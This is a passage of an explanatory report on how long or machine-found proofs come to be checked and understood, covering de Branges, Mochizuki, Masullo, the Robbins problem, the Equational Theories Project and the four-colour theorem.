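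In *Many more odd zeta values are irrational*, Fischler, Lai and colleagues (2026) likewise started from a proof by GPT-6 Astra and simplified it until a reader with a good basic knowledge of mathematics could follow it. They stress that mathematicians had created all the ingredients before the recent AI tools appeared, and they find it more exciting to understand the structures behind these proofs than to settle whether one number after another is irrational.

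None of this extends Apéry's recurrence to ζ(5). Leibtag and colleagues, who worked without a language model, showed that all the classical constructions since 1978 are paths through a single kind of multidimensional grid, where different directions give different fractions for the same number. They used this grid to find better fractions for ζ(3) and a second proof of Lai's theorem. For ζ(5) they point to Fauzan's determinants, which come from a different approach.

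## Long proofs that experts struggled to read: de Branges, Mochizuki and Masullo

Apéry's claims could be tested on a calculator, but a proof that runs to hundreds of pages can't be checked that way. Before formal proofs became common, its author had to persuade other people to read it. Louis de Branges persuaded others to read his 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which specialists then shortened to four pages. Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and experts still disagree about whether it is valid. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis appeared a few hours after Alpöge's certified proof, and readers reported problems in it the same day.

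### The Bieberbach conjecture

In 1916 the German mathematician Ludwig Bieberbach studied functions of a complex number *z* of the form

*f*(*z*) = *z* + *a*₂*z*² + *a*₃*z*³ + …

on the unit disk, the points less than 1 away from the origin. He wanted to know about the functions that are one-to-one, meaning that they never send two points of the disk to the same place. The function *z* + *z*² is not one of them, because it sends both −0.4 and −0.6 to −0.24. Bieberbach conjectured that if *f* is one-to-one, the absolute value of *a*ₙ is at most *n* for every *n*, and he proved this for *a*₂. The function *z* + 2*z*² + 3*z*³ + … is one-to-one and reaches every one of these limits.

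By the early 1980s specialists had proved the conjecture only up to *a*₆. In 1984 de Branges, a French-American analyst at Purdue University in Indiana, announced a proof for all *n*. It came at the end of a typescript of nearly 400 pages, most of it about his own theory of infinite-dimensional spaces of functions. He had also previously announced several results that turned out to be wrong, so few people in the United States were eager to read it.

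He found readers in Leningrad, where he spent part of that spring on an academic exchange. The seminar on function theory at the Steklov Institute included Isaak Milin, who had made a stronger conjecture in 1971 that implied Bieberbach's. De Branges had proved Milin's conjecture. The seminar worked through the argument with de Branges over several weeks and confirmed it. Its members also found that the proof needed little of the general theory in the typescript and could be written in the classical language they all knew.

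### How the proof works

Milin's conjecture is about the logarithm of *f*(*z*)/*z*. Write it as *c*₁*z* + *c*₂*z*² + …, so that *c*₁ = *a*₂ and *c*₂ = *a*₃ − *a*₂²/2. The conjecture is that for each *n*, the sum

*n*(|*c*₁|² − 4) + (*n* − 1)(2|*c*₂|² − 4/2) + … + 1 · (*n*|*c*ₙ|² − 4/*n*)

is never above zero. For *n* = 2 this simplifies to |*c*₁|² + |*c*₂|² ≤ 5, from which Bieberbach's bound on *a*₃ follows quickly. Let *u* be |*c*₁|². Since *a*₃ = *c*₂ + *c*₁²/2, its absolute value is at most √(5 − *u*) + *u*/2, and the largest value of that expression is 3, at *u* = 4.

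To prove Milin's inequality, de Branges used a technique that Charles Loewner introduced in 1923. Loewner let the region covered by *f* grow over time until it filled the whole plane, which changes the coefficients *c* gradually. De Branges also let the weights *n*, *n* − 1, …, 1 change over time, ending at zero. He chose them so that the weighted sum never falls, provided that each weight only decreases. Because the sum ends at zero and never falls, it cannot start above zero.

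For *n* = 2 the weights at time *t* are 4*e*^(−*t*) − 2*e*^(−2*t*) and *e*^(−2*t*). They start at 2 and 1, and a little calculus shows that both only decrease. For larger *n* the formulas become complicated, and de Branges at first could not prove that the weights always decrease. He asked Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, to test the claim on a computer, and it held in every case Gautschi tried. Gautschi then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on the polynomials involved, and learned that Askey and George Gasper had already proved the inequality in 1976, for quite different reasons.

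### From 400 pages to four

De Branges published a 16-page version of his proof in *Acta Mathematica* in 1985. In the same year, Carl FitzGerald and Christian Pommerenke published an eight-page version that uses only classical function theory and the Askey–Gasper inequality. Lenard Weinstein's four-page proof of 1991 handles all values of *n* at once by combining the inequalities into a single power series. It replaces the Askey–Gasper inequality with an old formula for Legendre polynomials, the polynomials that Beukers had used for ζ(3).

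Herbert Wilf showed in 1994 that the functions at the centre of Weinstein's apparently new proof were essentially the derivatives of de Branges's weights, so its core had already been in the typescript. Specialists had become certain of the proof within months, and about ten years later students could learn a full proof from John Conway's 1995 graduate textbook.

The 400 pages were a poor measure of how hard the proof was to understand, because de Branges had also written up the theory that led him to it. A reader who had never seen a shorter version could not easily tell which pages the proof needed.

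### De Branges and the Riemann hypothesis

De Branges believed that the same general theory would prove the Riemann hypothesis. In June 2004 he announced a proof and put 124 pages on his website. He revised it repeatedly, replaced it in December 2007 with a more ambitious one, and later released several more versions. A 74-page manuscript he was circulating in 2016 did not end with a proof.

Hardly any experts studied these papers closely, even though de Branges had been right about the Bieberbach conjecture when others doubted him. One reason is that Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li, a former student of his, had already tested the approach. De Branges had shown that a set of conditions would imply the Riemann hypothesis. The conditions require certain quantities never to be negative, and in a 2000 paper Conrey and Li showed that the functions relevant to the hypothesis do not meet them. De Branges's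 later manuscripts did not cite that paper. They also relied mostly on his own earlier work, which only a handful of people had mastered.

People who claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis have generally struggled to find readers. The number theory and physics archive's *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* collects dozens of claimed proofs and repeats a joke that it is "easier to prove the RH than to get someone to read your proof". Its editor suggests that university lecturers give the more serious ones to students to take apart. But experts do look at some of them. When Li posted a claimed proof in July 2008, others found a crucial flaw and he withdrew it within days.

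### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* of whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such a triple is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 3, 5 and 2, so the radical is 30. Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser conjectured in 1985 that, for any exponent above 1, only finitely many triples have *c* larger than the radical raised to that exponent. For exponent 1.4, 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these triples, since 30^1.4 is about 117.

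Number theorists care about the conjecture because it has many consequences. Suppose, for instance, that *c* were always less than the square of the radical. If *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* for some positive whole numbers without a common factor, the radical would be at most *xyz*, so *z*^*n* would be less than (*xyz*)², which is less than *z*⁶. Then *n* would have to be less than 6, which would prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent from 6 up.

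Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University who had proved important theorems in the 1990s, posted four papers on his website on 30 August 2012. They ran to about 500 pages, relied on hundreds more pages of his earlier work, and introduced many new terms for what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. He wrote surveys and answered questions at length, but he declined to lecture on the theory abroad. Experts held workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016, and many who attended left without seeing how the theory led to the abc conjecture.

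### Corollary 3.12

The dispute is about Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki attaches an elliptic curve to each triple and wants to bound a number *h*, which grows with the logarithm of *abc*. The conjecture follows if *h* is at most a suitable multiple of the logarithm of the radical. He picks a prime ℓ and multiplies *h* by 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to the square of (ℓ − 1)/2. Together with estimates in the fourth paper, Corollary 3.12 implies that the average of these multiples is at most *h* plus an error that depends on the radical.

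With ℓ = 7, the multiples are *h*, 4*h* and 9*h*, and their average is 14*h*/3. The corollary would then give 14*h*/3 ≤ *h* + error, so *h* would be at most 3/11 of the error, which is the kind of bound he needs.

It is hard to see why a number should be nearly as large as several times itself. Mochizuki's construction uses many copies of the same number systems. He transfers only part of the structure from one copy to another, such as multiplication without addition, and then reconstructs the rest. The reconstruction is not exact, and the blurring he allows for produces the error term.

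Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week discussing this with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018, and published a report that year, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. They simplified the construction by treating identical copies as the same object, then checked whether the ways of matching up the different copies of the real numbers were consistent. By their account, the factors 1, 4, 9 and so on have to appear somewhere in the matching. They say the inconsistency can be removed only by allowing enough blurring to cover these factors, and the inequality then places no constraint on *h*.

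Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and that their simplifications had destroyed it. He argued that the copies are identical as structures, but that the proof depends on treating them as distinct. In a later essay he compared this with how geometers make a sphere-like surface by gluing two copies of a plane along a map that sends *t* to 1/*t*. If someone treated the two planes as redundant copies of one plane, the gluing would seem to require *t* = 1/*t*, which is absurd.

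The comparison shows that identifying copies isn't always safe, but it doesn't show that Scholze and Stix were wrong to do so. To settle that, someone would have to spell out how the inequality follows when the copies are kept apart. Scholze complained in a 2021 review that most proofs in the second and third papers are only a few lines long and refer the reader back to the definitions. Mochizuki considers the written argument complete.

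### Publication and formalisation

The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was the journal's chief editor, but the journal said he took no part in the decision to publish them. Publication changed few minds. A small group of mathematicians, mostly connected with Kyoto, say they have followed the proof, and some of them wrote a paper with Mochizuki that derives explicit estimates from it. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona thinks the critics found a real gap and that he can repair it, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts his repair.

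Formal proof offers a way to avoid the dispute over who has understood whom. In 2025 Mochizuki turned to Lean, describing it as perhaps the only technology that could free mathematical truth from social and political pressures. By the end of that year nobody had produced a Lean proof of Corollary 3.12.

Length is a much smaller obstacle to formalization than it was, since Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. But Claude had a published argument that specialists agreed on. To formalize Corollary 3.12, someone has to write down which copy corresponds to which and why the inequality follows, which is where Scholze and Stix got stuck. If the kernel accepted a formalization of this step, that would be decisive even for people who didn't understand the theory. A failed attempt would be less informative, because Mochizuki could reply that the translator had misread the papers.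 Likewise, a formal proof of abc by another route would settle the conjecture but not the dispute over Mochizuki's proof.

### Masullo's draft

Masullo's proof became public in a hurry. Vakil (2026) posted the draft, *The Music of the Primes*, in *Hurried Announcement* on 20 November 2026, just before chairing a long meeting of the American Mathematical Society as its president. He wrote that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months, that it was "so far looking good", and that it was "all human, with no AI". Conrad and Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing and show it to enough people before announcing anything.

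Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) describes Masullo as an Italian researcher who has worked with Conrad for more than ten years. Masullo had spent twelve years on the draft, in which he tries to prove the hypothesis for a wider family of functions than the Dirichlet L-functions.

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, outlines the argument. Masullo wants to prove a trace formula. The trace of a square table of numbers is the sum of its diagonal entries, which always equals the sum of certain other numbers called eigenvalues. For example, the table with rows 2, 1 and 1, 2 has trace 4 and eigenvalues 3 and 1. A trace formula computes the same trace in both ways, and here one side involves the primes and the other the zeros. In 1998 the French mathematician Alain Connes found such a formula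 for any finite set of primes and showed that a version for all primes at once would be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for the whole family.

Masullo tries to go from finitely many primes to all of them. He splits the infinite table into pieces, prime by prime, and claims that all but finitely many primes contribute zero to the trace, which would leave only the case Connes had dealt with. He then takes the unusual step of changing how he measures the sizes of functions so that zeros far from the critical line disappear from the formula.

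A simpler example shows how a change of measure can do this. Let the size of a polynomial be the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. A polynomial's value at *x* = 1/2 is then never larger than its size, but *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on all have size 1, and their values at *x* = 2 grow without limit. Mathematicians say that, with this measure of size, taking the value at 1/2 is continuous but taking the value at 2 is not. In Masullo's setting, taking the value at a zero is continuous only if the zero lies within a narrow band around the critical line, so only those zeros can contribute. Weil's explicit formula links the primes to all the zeros, wherever they are. If the formula also holds with only the zeros in the band, there can't be any others. The band can be as narrow as one likes, so every zero would then lie on the critical line. Masullo sums this up in his introduction by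 calling the hypothesis a topological phenomenon.

### What readers found in it

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in it "with the assistance of different AI models" (quoted in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He thanked them and wrote that every doubt would have to be resolved to the community's satisfaction before anyone could accept the proof.

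Some of the problems are visible without a model. According to APPSO, more than 300 pages in the early chapters are fairly complete, but the draft thins out where the argument gets difficult:

- The section on page 514 that should assemble the separate pieces consists of a heading and a footnote reading "Include section."
- The theorem that the remaining primes contribute zero mentions a symbol *v* without saying whether it means every *v* or some particular one.
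- The chapter that should deduce the hypothesis from the trace formula is two pages long. One of its theorems consists of the words "Let *F* be a number field" and a note to find the correct statement.
- The next chapter uses a bound from a theorem that the draft never states.

The whole draft also contains 17 broken references, printed as question marks. APPSO reports that a reader on the web forum LessWrong, who went through the draft with AI tools, thought the formula for individual primes might be a real contribution. The reader also found that the step to all primes was missing, and that this step is almost as hard as the hypothesis.

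Masullo had anticipated part of this. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), he wrote in the manuscript that it contained all the core ideas and that many chapters were mature, but that he and Conrad knew of some scattered gaps, which he had hoped to close over the next year. "Scattered" understates the gaps, since the draft's final deduction consists mostly of headings. Il Post is right that omissions and small mistakes don't by themselves show that a method fails, but Connes's result makes this omission serious, because having the formula for finitely many primes but not for all of them leaves the difficult part still to be done.

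On 23 November, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post, quoted Conrad as describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", and reported that experts could not judge the method until the revision was finished. 凤凰网科技's *黎曼猜想同日迎来两份证明* (2026) relayed a report by the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar that people were also trying to put the argument into Lean. Lean tracks placeholders for missing proofs, so even a partial version could show exactly which statements Masullo still has to prove.

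### Why only one of them was absorbed

The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture was correct and complete. Masullo's draft is incomplete, and if Scholze and Stix are right, Mochizuki's proof is incorrect. More patient reading would not get a broken proof accepted. But readers did not know in advance which proofs were correct, and they found out in quite different ways.

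Experts could test the doubtful step in de Branges's proof without learning his theory. Gautschi needed only the formulas for the weights to check the inequality on a computer, and Askey recognized it over the telephone. Conrey and Li could also test de Branges's approach to the Riemann hypothesis without working through his theory, and their result gave other experts a good reason not to read hundreds of pages.

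Outsiders could test Mochizuki's final result, too. In October 2012 Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh pointed out that an inequality in the fourth paper conflicted with known facts about abc triples. Mochizuki acknowledged the mistake and changed the statement. But nobody has found a similar test for Corollary 3.12, which is stated in terms defined only within the theory.

Having willing readers mattered less than one might expect. The Leningrad seminar spent weeks on de Branges's proof, but other experts spent at least as long on Mochizuki's, and Conrad spent months on Masullo's. Mochizuki also answered his critics in great detail, but mostly in his own vocabulary. De Branges's readers were able to restate his argument in their own terms, and in doing so found that most of the typescript was unnecessary. Milin and his colleagues knew what to look for because they had already shown that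 an inequality about logarithms would be enough to prove the Bieberbach conjecture.

Masullo's draft is closer to de Branges's in this respect. It builds on the work of Weil and Connes, which many number theorists know, and the formula for individual primes might be useful to them even if the rest fails. They also know which step to examine first, because Connes identified it in the 1990s.

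## The Robbins problem: a machine's proof put into human terms

De Branges could answer his readers' questions in person in Leningrad, but readers of the proof that settled the Robbins problem in 1996 had nobody to ask, because a computer program had found it. William McCune wrote the program, EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The proof had no commentary, but it was only about fifteen equations long, so length was no obstacle to explaining it.

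### Robbins's equation

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". It also describes sets, with *x* + *y* standing for everything in *x* or *y* (or both) and n(*x*) for everything outside *x*. In 1933 the American mathematician Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them are the familiar rules that order and grouping do not matter in a sum. The third is

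n(n(*x*) + *y*) + n(n(*x*) + n(*y*)) = *x*.

For sets, the first term is the part of *x* outside *y*, the second is the part inside *y*, and together they make up *x*.

According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, an article based on one by McCune, Huntington's student Herbert Robbins soon proposed a replacement for the third equation that uses n one time fewer:

n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*.

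This also holds for sets. The two inner terms are everything outside both *x* and *y*, and the part of *y* outside *x*. Together they make up everything outside *x*, so applying n gives *x* back. Sets are one example of a Robbins algebra, which is any system that obeys Robbins's equation and the two rules about sums. The Robbins problem was whether any Robbins algebra breaks other laws of Boolean algebra. Neither Huntington nor Robbins could answer it, and the logician Alfred Tarski gave it to many of his students and colleagues without success.

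### Winker's condition

Steve Winker heard of the problem from his adviser in 1979 and began looking for extra assumptions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. One that works is n(n(*x*)) = *x*. If we put n(*x*) in place of *x* in Robbins's equation and apply n to both sides, the double n's cancel and leave Huntington's equation.

Winker then found much weaker assumptions. McCune, in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, lists three, each of which Winker proved sufficient with the help of the one before:

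1. There is an element *C* with *C* + *C* = *C*.
2. There are elements *C* and *D* with *C* + *D* = *C*.
3. There are elements *C* and *D* with n(*C* + *D*) = n(*C*).

These conditions hold trivially in a Boolean algebra, because zero can serve as *D*. They are also easy to satisfy in any finite Robbins algebra, because adding an element to itself repeatedly gives multiples *x*, 2*x*, 3*x* and so on that must eventually repeat. If 3*x* = 7*x*, for instance, then *C* = 3*x* and *D* = 4*x* meet the second condition. A counterexample to Robbins's conjecture would therefore have to be infinite.

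Winker proved the last two conditions sufficient by hand in the early 1980s, using search results from theorem-proving programs. The remaining task was to show that every Robbins algebra contains a suitable pair *C* and *D*. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports no significant mathematical progress on this until EQP's proof.

### Eight days of rewriting

McCune started EQP with two lines:

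```
n(n(n(y)+x)+n(x+y)) = x
n(x+y) != n(x)
```

The first is Robbins's equation with its terms in a different order. The second negates Winker's third condition, since it means that n(*x* + *y*) never equals n(*x*). EQP derived new equations from the first line until one of them contradicted the second.

It did this mainly by substituting equations into one another. For example, put n(*x* + *y*) in place of *x* and n(*y*) + *x* in place of *y* in the first line. The left side then contains the expression n(n(n(*y*) + *x*) + n(*x* + *y*)), which by the same equation is just *x*. What remains is a new equation:

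n(*x* + n(*x* + n(*y*) + n(*x* + *y*))) = n(*x* + *y*).

The difficulty is that there are far too many such steps. Because order and grouping do not matter in a sum, two long expressions can match in an enormous number of ways. McCune made EQP use only the simplest matches, which in some cases cut the inferences from a pair of equations from millions to tens. The restriction could have blocked every route to a proof, so it was a gamble. He ran fourteen searches lasting several days each, with different limits on the length of equations and different rules for choosing the next one, and used about five weeks of processor time. The search that worked took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, and ended on 10 October 1996 with

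n(n(n(*x*) + *x*) + n(n(*x*) + *x*) + *x* + *x* + *x* + *x*) = n(n(n(*x*) + *x*) + *x* + *x* + *x*).

This is Winker's condition, with n(n(*x*) + *x*) + *x* + *x* + *x* as *C* and n(n(*x*) + *x*) + *x* as *D*.

McCune used EQP's proof to guide an older program, Otter, to a proof with every step written out. A much simpler program then checked the steps, as Lean's kernel does, so no one had to trust EQP. People also went through the proof by hand. In this report's terms, the proof was soon certified and followed, but not yet explained.

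### What people made of the equations

The online journal *Mathesis Universalis* (1997) linked to a presentation of Otter's proof by ILF, a program that turned machine proofs into readable text. In 1998 the German logician Bernd Dahn published a revision of the proof for algebraists in the *Journal of Algebra*. He gave short names to recurring expressions and arranged the steps as lemmas.

Naming expressions makes a surprising difference. Let *z* be n(n(*x*) + *x*), which in a Boolean algebra is zero. Let *p* be n(*z* + 3*x*) and *q* be n(2*z* + 4*x*), so that EQP's final equation is simply *q* = *p*. Four earlier equations in its proof then become

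n(*p* + *x*) = *z*, n(*p* + *z*) = *x*, n(*q* + *x*) = *z*, n(*q* + *z*) = *x*.

In a Boolean algebra, these equations make *p* and *q* the complement of *x*, the element that n turns *x* into. So the proof ends by showing that *x* has only one complement of this kind. To see why, take EQP's first line with *q* in place of *x* and *p* + *x* in place of *y*:

n(n(n(*p* + *x*) + *q*) + n(*p* + *q* + *x*)) = *q*.

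Since n(*p* + *x*) is *z* and n(*z* + *q*) is *x*, this reduces to n(*x* + n(*p* + *q* + *x*)) = *q*. Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the left side unchanged but makes the right side *p*, so *p* = *q*.

This part of the proof has an idea that a student could remember. The derivation of the four equations is harder to motivate. The first, n(*p* + *x*) = *z*, depends on several long intermediate equations, and it is difficult to see why anyone would think of them.

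Louis Kauffman, a knot theorist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, kept EQP's route but made the individual steps easier to see. In his diagrams a box around an expression stands for n, and expressions side by side are added. With parentheses for boxes, Robbins's equation becomes ((*x* *y*)(*x* (*y*))) = *x*. The order and grouping of expressions within a box don't matter, so a reader doesn't have to apply the rules about sums and only has to look for one pattern of nested boxes inside another.

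The human versions were useful for further checking. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) drew on Dahn's results for a formal proof in the proof assistant Mizar. But the human versions did little to change how mathematicians saw the theorem. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, experts had studied EQP's proofs carefully but had gained "little insight into the nature of the problem", and every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's. Veroff noted on the web page *Robbins Algebra* (2002) that people still presented the result as a sequence of separate proofs, and offered a single derivation of Huntington's equation, again from Otter.

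The answer itself probably discouraged further work. Because every Robbins algebra is Boolean, the theorem mainly provides a shorter list of axioms for something already familiar. If some had not been Boolean, mathematicians would have had a new kind of object to study.

### Twenty-two million implications

The Robbins problem asks whether one set of laws implies another. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that Tao launched in September 2024 to answer about 22 million simpler questions of this kind. Participants considered sets with a single operation, written ◇, and the 4,694 laws that use it at most four times, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. For every pair of laws, they wanted to know whether the first implies the second.

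More than fifty people took part, and Lean checked their contributions. By 14 April 2025 they had settled all the questions. About 8.2 million of the implications are true, but most follow from others, for example by chaining two together. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automated provers such as Vampire and Prover9 (a successor to Otter) found these proofs quickly. Language models contributed little beyond programming help.

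The members left most of these proofs as the programs produced them. One program, MagmaEgg, wrote proofs as nested strings of the letters T, C, S and R, which stand for basic rules of equality. Often there was little to explain. For example, in the law *x* = (*y* ◇ *z*) ◇ *y*, *x* does not appear on the right, so every element equals the same expression and there is only one element. The Equational Theories Project's *Equivalence with the constant and singleton laws* covers 815 laws that imply this for much the same reason, and the members generated the Lean proofs largely by search-and-replace.

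Other proofs took work to explain. The law *x* = (*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ ((*x* ◇ *z*) ◇ *z*) also allows only one element, but before the project, every known proof of this had come from a computer. The project's first proof was a translation of prover output "with zero insight" (Le Floch, 2025, *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2*). Bruno Le Floch, a member of the project, replaced it in May 2025 with a proof that people can read, though Prover9 had suggested some of its lemmas.

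The main lemma in Le Floch's proof is that for every element *a* there is an element *e* with (*a* ◇ *e*) ◇ *e* = *a*. Putting this into the law gives *a* = (*y* ◇ *a*) ◇ *a* for every *y*. The last part of the law, (*x* ◇ *z*) ◇ *z*, therefore equals *z*, and the law simplifies to *x* = (*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ *z*. For any *a*, *b* and *c*, this shorter law gives *a* = (*a* ◇ *a*) ◇ *c*, so *a* ◇ *b* = ((*a* ◇ *a*) ◇ *c*) ◇ *b*, which equals *c* by the same law. Since *c* could be anything, all elements are equal.

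Tao then formalized an early version of this proof in Lean in 48 minutes, working line by line while AI tools filled in many steps. He said he had worked "without any conception of the big picture", so a person can formalize even a readable proof without understanding it.

### Shortening the hardest proof

Of the true implications, Vampire took longest to prove that the law *x* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ ((*z* ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*)) implies *x* ◇ *y* = *x*. It needed 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for the previous example. When Le Floch joked that the real challenge was a human-readable proof, Buzzard replied, "Surely the real challenge is to produce a human-understandable proof!"

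In *A (semi)-autoformalization challenge*, Tao (2025) posted Vampire's argument as 66 steps and invited people to find a better one. Within three days, Michael Kinyon had a 27-step proof from Prover9, which he rewrote for human readers, and Le Floch had a three-page proof. Le Floch spent about six hours getting a working Lean proof, five and a half cleaning it up, and two making it readable.

In January 2026 Lydia Kondylidou, Marijn Heule and Jasmin Blanchette reported a tool that automatically cut the proof to 21 steps and shortened the proofs of 1,431 other problems from the project by about 45%. Le Floch thought his own version was easier to read mainly because its expressions were short and he had named the ones that recurred. The tool did not yet take expression length into account. The number of steps is evidently a poor measure of readability, and names helped here much as they did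 with EQP's proof.

### An explanation that led somewhere

One machine proof also gave the members a better grip on an open question. They wanted to know whether, in finite systems, the law

*x* = *y* ◇ (*x* ◇ ((*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*))

implies *x* = ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*. On 7 December 2024 Jose Brox posted a Prover9 proof that it does under an extra assumption about multiplying on the right. Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, a discussion thread on the question, wrote that this "feels like an important clue". Matthew Bolan picked out the key steps that same day, and Tao reduced them to a few lines.

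Their argument uses the fact that, in a finite system with this law, *y* ◇ *a* = *y* ◇ *b* only if *a* = *b*. Suppose some *y* satisfies *y* ◇ *x* = *x*. The law then becomes *x* = *y* ◇ (*x* ◇ (*x* ◇ *y*)), and cancelling *y* gives *x* = *x* ◇ (*x* ◇ *y*). Putting *x* for *y* in the original law gives *x* = *x* ◇ (*x* ◇ ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*)). Comparing the two and cancelling *x* twice gives *y* = (*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*, so ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*) ◇ *x* = *y* ◇ *x* = *x*, as required.

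The extra assumption was therefore much stronger than necessary. The question comes down to whether every *x* has a *y* with *y* ◇ *x* = *x*. This version was far easier to think about, and Tao used it the same day to suggest what a counterexample might look like. The question and its mirror image were still open in December 2025, and the project's website has a chapter on partial results.

### What the provers may have hidden

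Bolan and colleagues suspect that they missed some interesting human-readable proofs by using automated provers so early. Once Vampire had settled an implication, nobody had much reason to look for another argument. They did work out a substantial theory for the law *x* = *x* ◇ ((*y* ◇ *z*) ◇ (*x* ◇ *z*)), to show what it does not imply. Finite counterexamples later made that theory unnecessary, and it would not exist if someone had found them first.

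People can also predict the answers without understanding them. The members trained a small neural network that guessed whether one law implies another with 99.7% accuracy. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, announced a contest with the mathematician Damek Davis to see how well a short, readable "cheat sheet" could capture the 22 million results. A good sheet would be easier to learn from than the network, but its rules could still predict an implication reliably without showing why it holds.

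## Accepted without a full explanation: four colours, Kepler and the finite simple groups

Dahn and Kauffman could make the Robbins proof readable partly because it was short. Other famous theorems have proofs that divide into hundreds or thousands of cases, where naming a few recurring expressions would not help much. The best known are the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing balls, and the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians accept all three, and proof assistants have certified them, but nobody has found an explanation for them like the one modular forms gave for Apéry's numbers.

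### Kempe's argument and its gap

By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner do not count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie, who had studied in London, asked in 1852 whether this was true.

Mathematicians replace the map with a network that has a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours. They can add lines until every region is a triangle, because any colouring that works with the extra lines also works without them.

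In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published a proof of the four colour theorem that people believed for eleven years. If the theorem were false, there would be a counterexample with as few dots as possible, and four colours would be enough for every smaller network. Kempe first showed that some dot has at most five neighbours. In a network of triangles, Euler's formula implies that if you subtract each dot's number of neighbours from 6 and add up the results, you get exactly 12, so at least one dot has fewer than six neighbours. Every network of triangles with at least four dots therefore contains a dot with three, four or five neighbours. Mathematicians call such a list of arrangements unavoidable.

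Kempe then tried to show that each arrangement on the list is reducible, which means that the smallest counterexample cannot contain it. This is easy for a dot with three neighbours, because we can remove it, colour the rest, and put it back in a colour that its neighbours do not use.

Four neighbours cause difficulty only if they all have different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the missing dot. Consider the chain of all dots that can be reached from the red neighbour through red and blue dots alone. If this chain does not contain the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing dot. If the chain does contain the blue neighbour, part of it forms a closed loop with the missing dot, and the loop separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side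 of the loop then frees green without affecting the yellow neighbour.

For a dot with five neighbours, Kempe needed two such swaps at once. Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the first swap can change the chains the second depends on. This single case kept the problem open for another 86 years.

### Fifteen hundred cases

The natural repair was to use a list of larger reducible arrangements in place of the dot with five neighbours. In 1913 the American mathematician George Birkhoff found the first useful one, a diamond of four dots, each with five neighbours, inside a ring of six other dots. There are 31 ways to colour the ring, not counting renamings of the colours. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and swaps like Kempe's can turn each of the other fifteen into one that does. A person can check this in an afternoon, but a ring of 14 dots has 199,291 colourings.

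To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use a method called discharging. An early example, from 1904, shows that if every dot has at least five neighbours, some dot with five neighbours touches another dot with five or six. Give each dot a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and then move a fifth of a unit from each five-neighbour dot to each of its neighbours. The total is still 12. Suppose the claim were false. Then:

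- Dots with five neighbours would end at 0, because they start at 1 and give away five fifths.
- Dots with six neighbours would stay at 0.
- A dot with seven neighbours would start at −1 and gain at most 3/5, since no two of the five-neighbour dots around it could be next to each other. Larger dots would end even lower.

No dot would be above zero, and the charges could not add up to 12.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a full proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, using more than 300 discharging rules and a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements. They showed by hand that the list was unavoidable, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking that the arrangements were reducible. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify this proof in the 1990s and soon gave up. They decided it would be easier to make their own, and in 1997 they published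 one with 32 rules and 633 arrangements. A person would still need months to check the half of it that can be checked by hand.

Both teams relied on custom programs, and a bug in one could have hidden a bad case. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, removed that worry in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq that follows the 1997 argument. It includes both the programs and proofs that they are correct.

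### Newer proofs and what they explain

Later work still relies on computers. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) uses 8,202 arrangements, about thirteen times as many as the 1997 proof, because its result is different. Earlier proofs show that any network contains at least one reducible arrangement. The new proof shows that a network contains either a number of them proportional to its size or a similar number of obstructing cycles. An algorithm can then handle many at once and colour the network much faster. A large network may have only twelve dots with five neighbours, with every other dot having six, so the list had to include a reducible arrangement made entirely of six-neighbour dots.

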